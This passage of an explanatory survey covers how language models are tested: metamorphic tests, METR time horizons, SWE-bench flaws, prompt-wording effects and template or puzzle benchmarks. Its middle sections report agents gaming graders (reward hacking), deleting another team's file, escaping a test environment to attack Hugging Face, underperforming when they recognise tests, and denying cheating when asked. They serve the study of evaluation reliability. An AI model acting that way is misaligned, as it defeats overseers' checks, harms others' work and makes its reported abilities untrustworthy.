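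The most common cause of false positives was a change to the input that altered the meaning too much, or too little when the relation required a different answer. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might well not recognise. Other false positives came from the way the tool compared outputs. In question answering, the similarity score often failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent answer. In relation extraction, "son" and "successor" are both correct for Charles II, but the tool could count a switch between them as a fault.

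Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 violations nine more times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems too optimistic when more than a third of the violations failed in half the runs or fewer. Repetition also doesn't separate real faults from false positives. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of real faults and 23% of false positives failed every time, because rerunning a test doesn't correct a badly altered question.

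### Comparison with labelled tests

The source inputs came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two kinds of test. The table shows the share of all tests in each category (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

| | Answer to source input correct | Answer to source input wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

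The labels flagged 37% of cases and the relations flagged 21%. When the model's original answer was wrong, the relation still held almost three-quarters of the time, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the follow-up.

The researchers describe the 11% in the lower left as faults that labelled tests miss, but some of these are false positives. When a change should leave the answer the same, the label for the source input is also the right answer to the follow-up, so a tester with labels could have marked both answers and caught many of the same faults. The method is most useful where there are no labels, as is usual when a company tests a model on its own documents.

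### Results on newer models

Models newer than GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 handle ordinary rewording well. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing produced mismatched answers about 13% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4.1 on one dataset. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that both models gave answers with the same central meaning when asked questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each and in five different forms.

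Violations are much more frequent when the rewording is logically exact but unnatural. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took reasoning problems written in both English and formal logic. They rewrote the formula using a law of logic, had a language model translate the changed part back into English, and checked whether the model under test still gave the same verdict of true, false or unknown. In a companion paper on the software, also titled *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) explain that the automated theorem prover Z3 checks that rewriting rules preserve the logic.

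Across 3,091 pairs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its verdict on 20.8%, GPT-5.2 on 26.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner on 29.4%. Llama 3.3, an older open model, changed its verdict on 25.4%, so the stronger models were not always more consistent. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's rate to 18.6%.

Reordering or repeating the premises caused the fewest violations, 16% on average, while rewriting the conclusion caused 34%. One rewritten conclusion was "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one", which is equivalent to the original because the added part is false. Few users would type that. These rates are good evidence that the models do not apply logic uniformly, but weak evidence about how often users will get inconsistent answers.

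### Whether the change preserves the meaning

The theorem prover guarantees only that the formulas are equivalent, but the model under test is given English text. To check the translations, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 violations and had GPT-5.4 screen them. It flagged 54, and human reviewers found that five of those were false reports, or 1.4% of the sample. This is far lower than the rates in the 2025 study, though nobody checked the 306 cases that GPT-5.4 had passed.

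Tests that change prompts in less controlled ways are much less reliable. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with altered prompts in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. Automatic graders flagged 312 failures, but people confirmed only 19 of them.

Sometimes the stated relation is doubtful. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul et al., 2025) adapted CheckList's categories to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and both models scored lowest on negation in question answering. The formula for that relation requires the answer to flip, but in the paper's example "common" becomes "not uncommon", which means much the same. If the graders followed the formula, they would have failed a model that correctly answered no to both questions.

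In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) used models' answers to catch such mistakes. They had GPT-4o reword mathematical theorems and asked nine models whether each version was true. If at least six models accepted the original and rejected the rewording, they suspected the rewording. In one category, 7 of the 15 rewordings they audited had changed the meaning, typically by turning a one-way statement into "if and only if", so the models that rejected them were right. The same check on MathCheck, a published benchmark, found 4 bad paraphrases in 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models. The check costs under $10, but a person still has to review what it flags, because a real weakness shared by most models would produce the same pattern.

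Even after this cleaning, some models remained inconsistent. All nine models judged 43 theorems correctly in the original wording. At least one rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 5% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 42%. Repeated sampling showed that nearly all of Haiku's changes were systematic rather than the result of random decoding.

### Consistent errors and unknown causes

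All the theorems in that test were true, so a model that answered "false" every time would have been consistent but always wrong. Real models are also consistently wrong on some problems. On the logic problems, GPT-5.2 was right on both versions in 56.8% of pairs and changed its verdict in 26.8%. In the remaining 16.4%, it gave the same wrong verdict both times, and a test that only compares the two answers counts those pairs as passes.

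The cause of a violation is also unclear. Terragni contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failing test usually leads a programmer to a piece of code. With a language model, the fault may lie in the prompt, the surrounding software or the training, and changing the prompt may only hide it. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the violations they found that models approximate reasoning by matching patterns. That may be true, but trouble parsing awkward sentences would produce many of the same violations, and comparing verdicts is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

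Terragni recommends choosing five to ten relations that suit a particular system, running them after every change of model or prompt, and watching for a rise in the failure rate. False positives matter less this way, because a bad test pair that fails every time does not affect the trend. But the rate can also change when nothing visible has changed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a directional test with 30 engineering problems, each paired with a flawed version that the model should reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 in a later one with the same prompts, reported model name and software. Grading may account for part of the drop, because the later replies did not go through the same blind coding. Opus 4.8 rejected 7 in the first round and 9 in the later one, so the apparently large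 improvement between versions almost disappeared.

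## Behavioural evaluations of the most capable models

CheckList and most metamorphic tests check short answers to short prompts. The most capable models can also use a computer to write programs, run them and correct their mistakes over many steps. A capability evaluation measures this ability by giving a model long tasks and counting how many it completes.

### What goes into an evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs one of the best-known evaluations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. This program, called the grader, serves as the oracle.

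METR turns the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff first try the agent on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. This step is called elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and training to get a model to show its best performance. Staff then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with a limit on tokens and time. To provide a human baseline, skilled people also attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools.

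A score from a behavioural evaluation is evidence of a lower bound on the model's ability. If the agent writes a working program, the model can do so with that scaffold, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time.

This reasoning assumes that the successes are real. A model can score well without the ability the task is meant to measure if it has memorised the answer from its training data or exploits a flaw in the grader. If the grader rejects correct work, the lower bound still holds but is further below what the model can do.

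### How METR calculates a time horizon

The percentage of tasks solved means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are, so METR converts it into human working time in three steps.

First, METR measures how long each task takes a person. The people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

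Second, it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, to predict the chance of success from the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR fits h and β to the results. A larger β makes the curve steeper.

Third, it finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the 50% time horizon, and in the formula it equals h. An invented agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 would have these chances of success:

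| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is only one hour. With β = 2, the 80% horizon would be two hours. The 80% figure is more useful for someone who can't check every result, though it still allows one failure in five. The 99% horizon on the invented curve is about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

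A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with the mixed group.

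### Current figures and their uncertainty

The longest horizon for a public model has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, a figure Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

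METR needed new tasks because its old suite had few left that were hard for the best models. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or longer. By May, its results page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on the old suite, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Choices in the analysis also matter more when a suite has few hard tasks left. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

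The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

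METR thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it hires are new to each project. A two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, but someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

Progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking also makes it easier to train models. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

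Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he puts the METR-style figures at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He estimated the METR-style figures from the models' scores on a general capability index, so I would not rely on the exact ratios.

The direction of the gap is plausible because METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

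### Broken tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, became a standard test of programming ability. Each problem gives the model a description of a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The grader runs tests that the model can't see. Some pass only if the model has fixed the fault, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 problems from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers.

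Despite that review, many flawed problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one problem's tests covered three faults in a mathematical function, but its description covered only one of them.

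The auditors picked problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1. This pointed to contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data.

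OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its fix from the identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

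OpenAI stopped reporting an earlier coding benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% came from them. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, so faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them.

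### How the wording of a prompt changes the result

Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to reason in writing before it answers. Researchers measure the benefit by comparing the model's accuracy under this prompting with its accuracy when it answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the measured benefit depends heavily on how researchers obtain the direct answers.

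Ariel and colleagues tried two ways of getting direct answers from 29 open models, using 24 prompt templates for each method. In the first, they asked the model for the final answer without any working. In the second, they forced a direct answer by writing the start of the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens.

Many models reasoned in writing even when the prompt told them not to. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, these long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, appeared to gain 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought on MATH-500 when compared with its requested answers, and 16.0 when compared with its forced answers.

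The choice of method also changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. On GSM8K, rewording only the sentence that requested a final answer reversed the order in 13% of pairs, compared with 1% when the researchers forced the answer.

Using many templates averages out the effects of individual templates but doesn't solve this problem, since the two methods still agreed on only 80% of the GSM8K pairs. These rankings are by gain from chain-of-thought rather than overall ability, but any score can shift if a change of wording affects how much the model reasons before it answers.

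### Cheating

Agents sometimes get credit for a task without properly doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table shows results for seven of the 20 models.

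| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table could be sampling error. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be sampling error.

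Gray Swan's definition covers both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates also depend on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Cheating rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. A model's rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cheat in a different evaluation, especially one that uses teams of agents.

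According to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Their scores would have been a poor measure of the skill the test was designed to assess, although the escape itself was evidence of considerable hacking ability.

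### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. It could underperform on purpose in a capability evaluation, or behave well in a safety evaluation and badly afterwards. More tests of the same kind don't help, because n tests without a failure give a statistical bound on the failure rate only under the conditions of those tests.

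Models sometimes mention tests in their reasoning. While working on the `edit_only` problem, GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior", which was correct. One transcript can't show how often models do this or how often it changes their behaviour.

Evaluators can look for signs of strategic underperformance or cheating in what the model writes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. This method works only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's actions. Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested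 on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

### Remedies, and the problem of weak elicitation

Private tasks reduce contamination, and both METR and Gray Swan use them, but outsiders can't inspect them for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Evaluators can also replace old tasks with new ones, or generate new versions from templates, as GSM-Symbolic does for school mathematics. New tasks take more work to prepare as models improve. For example, timing two people on each of fifty 30-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours of skilled work.

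Reading transcripts helps evaluators detect cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before changing any scores. But marking a cheating run as a failure doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating.

Some code passes automatic tests but isn't good enough to use. One way to catch this is to grade a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the code). This standard is closer than automatic tests to what employers want, but it is less exact, since two maintainers can disagree about the same change.

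A low score can't prove that a model lacks an ability, even when evaluators try to rule out other causes. On MATH-500, the models in the study by Ariel and colleagues had far lower accuracy when forced to answer immediately than when allowed to reason. Someone who saw only the scores for immediate answers would have badly underestimated the models. METR tries several scaffolds and checks that the model had enough tokens. This rules out some causes of failure, but there could still be a better method that nobody has tried.

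As with the malware example, failed attempts don't establish that a model can't do something, and somebody might later give it better tools or further training. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers use low scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The same doubt applies to less worrying failures. When METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, the models may have lacked the judgement for the job or needed better instructions.

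## Tests generated from templates and puzzle simulators

METR's tasks are expensive because people have to write each one and then time other people doing it. When a task has an exact formal description, a program can generate the questions, as with the two-digit additions, and compute or check the answers. Most tests of this kind use school mathematics or logic puzzles. Some of the best-known claims that language models cannot reason come from these tests, and several of those claims were based on mistakes in the tests.

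### Making a template from one problem

GSM8K is a public collection of nearly 8,800 school mathematics problems, including 1,319 for testing. A high score on it may partly reflect memorised answers because of contamination. A template keeps a problem's structure and changes its details.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a complete template about a cook. She peels *a* shrimps a minute and sautés *b* of them in *t* minutes, and the question is how long she needs to peel and sauté *n* shrimps. The template also specifies:

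| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Ranges | *a* from 4 to 15; *b* from 20 to 50 in steps of 5; *t* from 5 to 20; *n* from 60 to 200 in steps of 10 |
| Conditions | *n* is divisible by *a* and by *b* |
| Answer | *n*/*a* + (*n*/*b*) × *t* |

The cook's name and the food vary too. With *a* = 6, *b* = 30, *t* = 10 and *n* = 90, Sophia peels shrimps for 15 minutes and sautés three batches for 10 minutes each, so the answer is 45 minutes. With *a* = 15, *b* = 50, *t* = 17 and *n* = 150, Claire peels clams for 10 minutes and sautés three batches for 17 minutes each, so the answer is 61 minutes. The template allows unrealistic combinations such as peeling clams.

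The divisibility conditions keep the question clear. If Sophia had 100 shrimps and a pan that holds 30, the last batch would be smaller than the others, and it would be unclear how long it takes to cook. Only 131 of the 1,260 combinations of *a*, *b* and *n* satisfy both conditions. With 16 values of *t*, that leaves 2,096 numerical versions of the problem.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made this method well known with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They wrote templates for 100 GSM8K problems, generated 50 versions of each, and gave the 5,000 questions to 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

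A mistake in a template affects every question generated from it, so the researchers used a program to confirm that each template's original numbers met its conditions and gave the original answer. They also read ten random versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

They also made the problems harder by adding one or two clauses. For example, a question about the price of a 60-minute phone call gained a cheaper rate after 25 minutes, then a 25% discount on bills over $10. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

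| Model | 100 originals | New versions | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
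| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 did worse on the new versions than on the originals, mostly by a few points. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Extra clauses lowered the small models' scores a lot, but o1-preview did slightly better with them than without.

Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered every model's score. Phi-3-mini's score fell the most, by about 65 percentage points from its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant clause, the stronger of the models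 tested this way improved little.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They argue that someone who understands a problem can solve it whatever names and numbers it uses.

### How much of the variation was chance

Part of the evidence in GSM-Symbolic was that a model's score varied between 50 sets of 100 questions. For Gemma2-9B, the gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points. Chance alone could produce a gap this large. If a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than this, with a standard deviation of 3.0.

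In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that an ideal reasoner's answers would not behave like coin tosses. If only the names change, such a reasoner should get the new version right if and only if it got the original right. That is true of an ideal reasoner, but it makes a single arithmetic slip count as evidence against reasoning. They accept that people's answers vary too, but think the variation is tiny.

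When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the score on the original questions, they treated the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the 100 original questions are also a sample, so the score on them has sampling error too. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the declines are not statistically significant when that error is included.

### The re-evaluation

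Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the basic experiment again on 20 of the open models, using a mixed-effects model to analyse the results. Answers to questions from the same template tend to be right or wrong together, so the mixed-effects model gives each template its own baseline:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a new version

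The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The baseline varies by template, but the effect of using a new version of a problem is a single number for each language model. Długosz and colleagues refitted the equation 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates to see how much this number depended on which 100 problems Apple had picked.

Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. The difference was statistically significant for only eight models. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average if there are no real effects, and after a correction for this, only phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

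The other models may also have declined. With 100 originals, a model can lose seven points and still miss the threshold, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. Nineteen drops out of 20 look like more than chance, but all the models answered the same originals, so if the new versions were harder, every model's score would tend to drop for that reason alone.

The new versions did contain larger numbers than the originals. Where the two distributions differ most, the share of integers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. This is partly because Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the ranges to get enough versions that met the divisibility conditions. They considered the larger numbers harmless because models handle numbers of that size accurately, but small errors add up over several steps. They found that Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K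 and 98.3% on the new versions. For a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, a loss of about two points from arithmetic.

Długosz and colleagues then added the size of the numbers in each question to their equation. With this change, being a new version no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models. They also asked the models to write a Python function, so that the computer did the arithmetic. In this format phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the new versions, so its decline, the most robust in the study, was probably due to weak arithmetic. The size of the numbers did not explain the decline for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, and Długosz and colleagues think these two models did rely on patterns from their training data.

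The largest decline in Apple's table, Gemma-7b's fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, also disappeared in the new runs, where the model scored 48.0% and 47.7%. Apple's table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version identical scores and standard deviations on the new versions, although their scores on the originals were 17 points apart. Someone may have entered one model's results twice.

Długosz and colleagues did not rerun the questions with extra clauses, relevant or irrelevant. They also tested no recent models and none above 30 billion parameters. The GSM-NoOp results therefore still stand, and larger numbers can't explain them. These results are the best evidence in the original paper, although some of the questions are doubtful. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer, $60, ignores the donation. Both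 o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which follows from a reasonable reading of "if".

### Searching for harder versions

A random sample of a problem's versions may miss the ones that a model fails. Mondorf and colleagues search for these with logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS). The search starts from one version and changes one variable at a time, within the template's ranges and conditions. It keeps the 16 versions that seem hardest, then repeats the process for 15 rounds.

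The program estimates difficulty by comparing the model's internal activations during an answer with its activations during 200 correct answers to the same template. An unusual pattern suggests a mistake. With Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong answer had a higher difficulty score than a right one 80% of the time. Using activations goes beyond behavioural testing. A simpler measure, based on how much the answer's text differs from the closest correct answer, did almost as well at 78%.

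For the typical template, Llama-3.1-8B got every surviving version wrong by the sixth round. The table compares accuracy on all versions the search visited with accuracy on an equal number of random versions.

| Model | Drop from GSM8K, random versions | Drop from GSM8K, searched versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

The result for the larger Qwen model partly fills the gap above 30 billion parameters. Random changes seem to have almost no effect on the model, but the search found many versions that it fails. Size alone doesn't predict these failures, because the drop for Llama-3.1-70B was only 2.3% even with the search.

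The search favours any version that makes the model fail, whatever the cause. Users do not choose their numbers this way, so these results do not estimate how often users will see mistakes. They also do not show that the model's logic is at fault. Mondorf and colleagues report that answers to versions of middling difficulty typically contained minor arithmetic errors, and that only the highest-scoring versions tended to produce seriously wrong reasoning.

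### How a simulator grades a plan

A template with an answer formula suits questions that have one right answer. In planning, many sequences of actions can reach the same goal, so a grader that compared a plan with a stored solution would reject valid alternatives. A simulator instead carries out the plan one action at a time.

PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied this approach to language models, using problems from research on automated planning. In the simplest ones, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. A formal language called PDDL defines each action by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block, and afterwards the hand is holding it. The grader checks these requirements at every step, updates the state and then compares the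 final state with the goal. PlanBench also has a "mystery" version that renames the actions and objects, which makes it harder for a model to rely on familiar words.

The Tower of Hanoi works the same way. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For each move, Apple's simulator checks that the pegs exist, that the starting peg isn't empty, that the disk is on top and that it won't land on a smaller one. In Barr and colleagues' terms for oracles, the simulator is both sound and complete, provided that the software extracts the moves correctly from the model's response.

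A simulator can also show where a plan goes wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. The first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. The model continued, and its output at move 63 stated that all the disks had arrived, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

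In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used simulators to make a stronger claim than the one in GSM-Symbolic. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size.

The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. At around eight disks, which take 255, the models' accuracy collapsed towards zero.

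In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes 11 crossings, but most of the models already failed at this size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, but the classic puzzle has three pairs and a boat for two.

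As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models started to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the algorithm for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

### Unsolvable puzzles and output limits

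The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he had meant it as a joke, and it contained many mistakes. But its claim that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution was correct.

Apple tested six or more pairs with a boat for three and counted every attempt as a failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirms the limits of three pairs for a boat of two and five pairs for a boat of three.

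Apple's simulator could not have revealed the mistake, because it only checks the plans it receives, and every plan for an impossible puzzle fails. A program that searches for solutions would have found the mistake. In a six-pair puzzle, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer. They point out that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

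Lawsen also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of tokens. This is wrong for eight disks, because the full solution takes roughly 2,550 tokens at about ten per move, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000. A revised version of the reply argues instead that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long, and it quotes a model's output to that effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves.

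Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

### Why a steady error rate looks like a collapse

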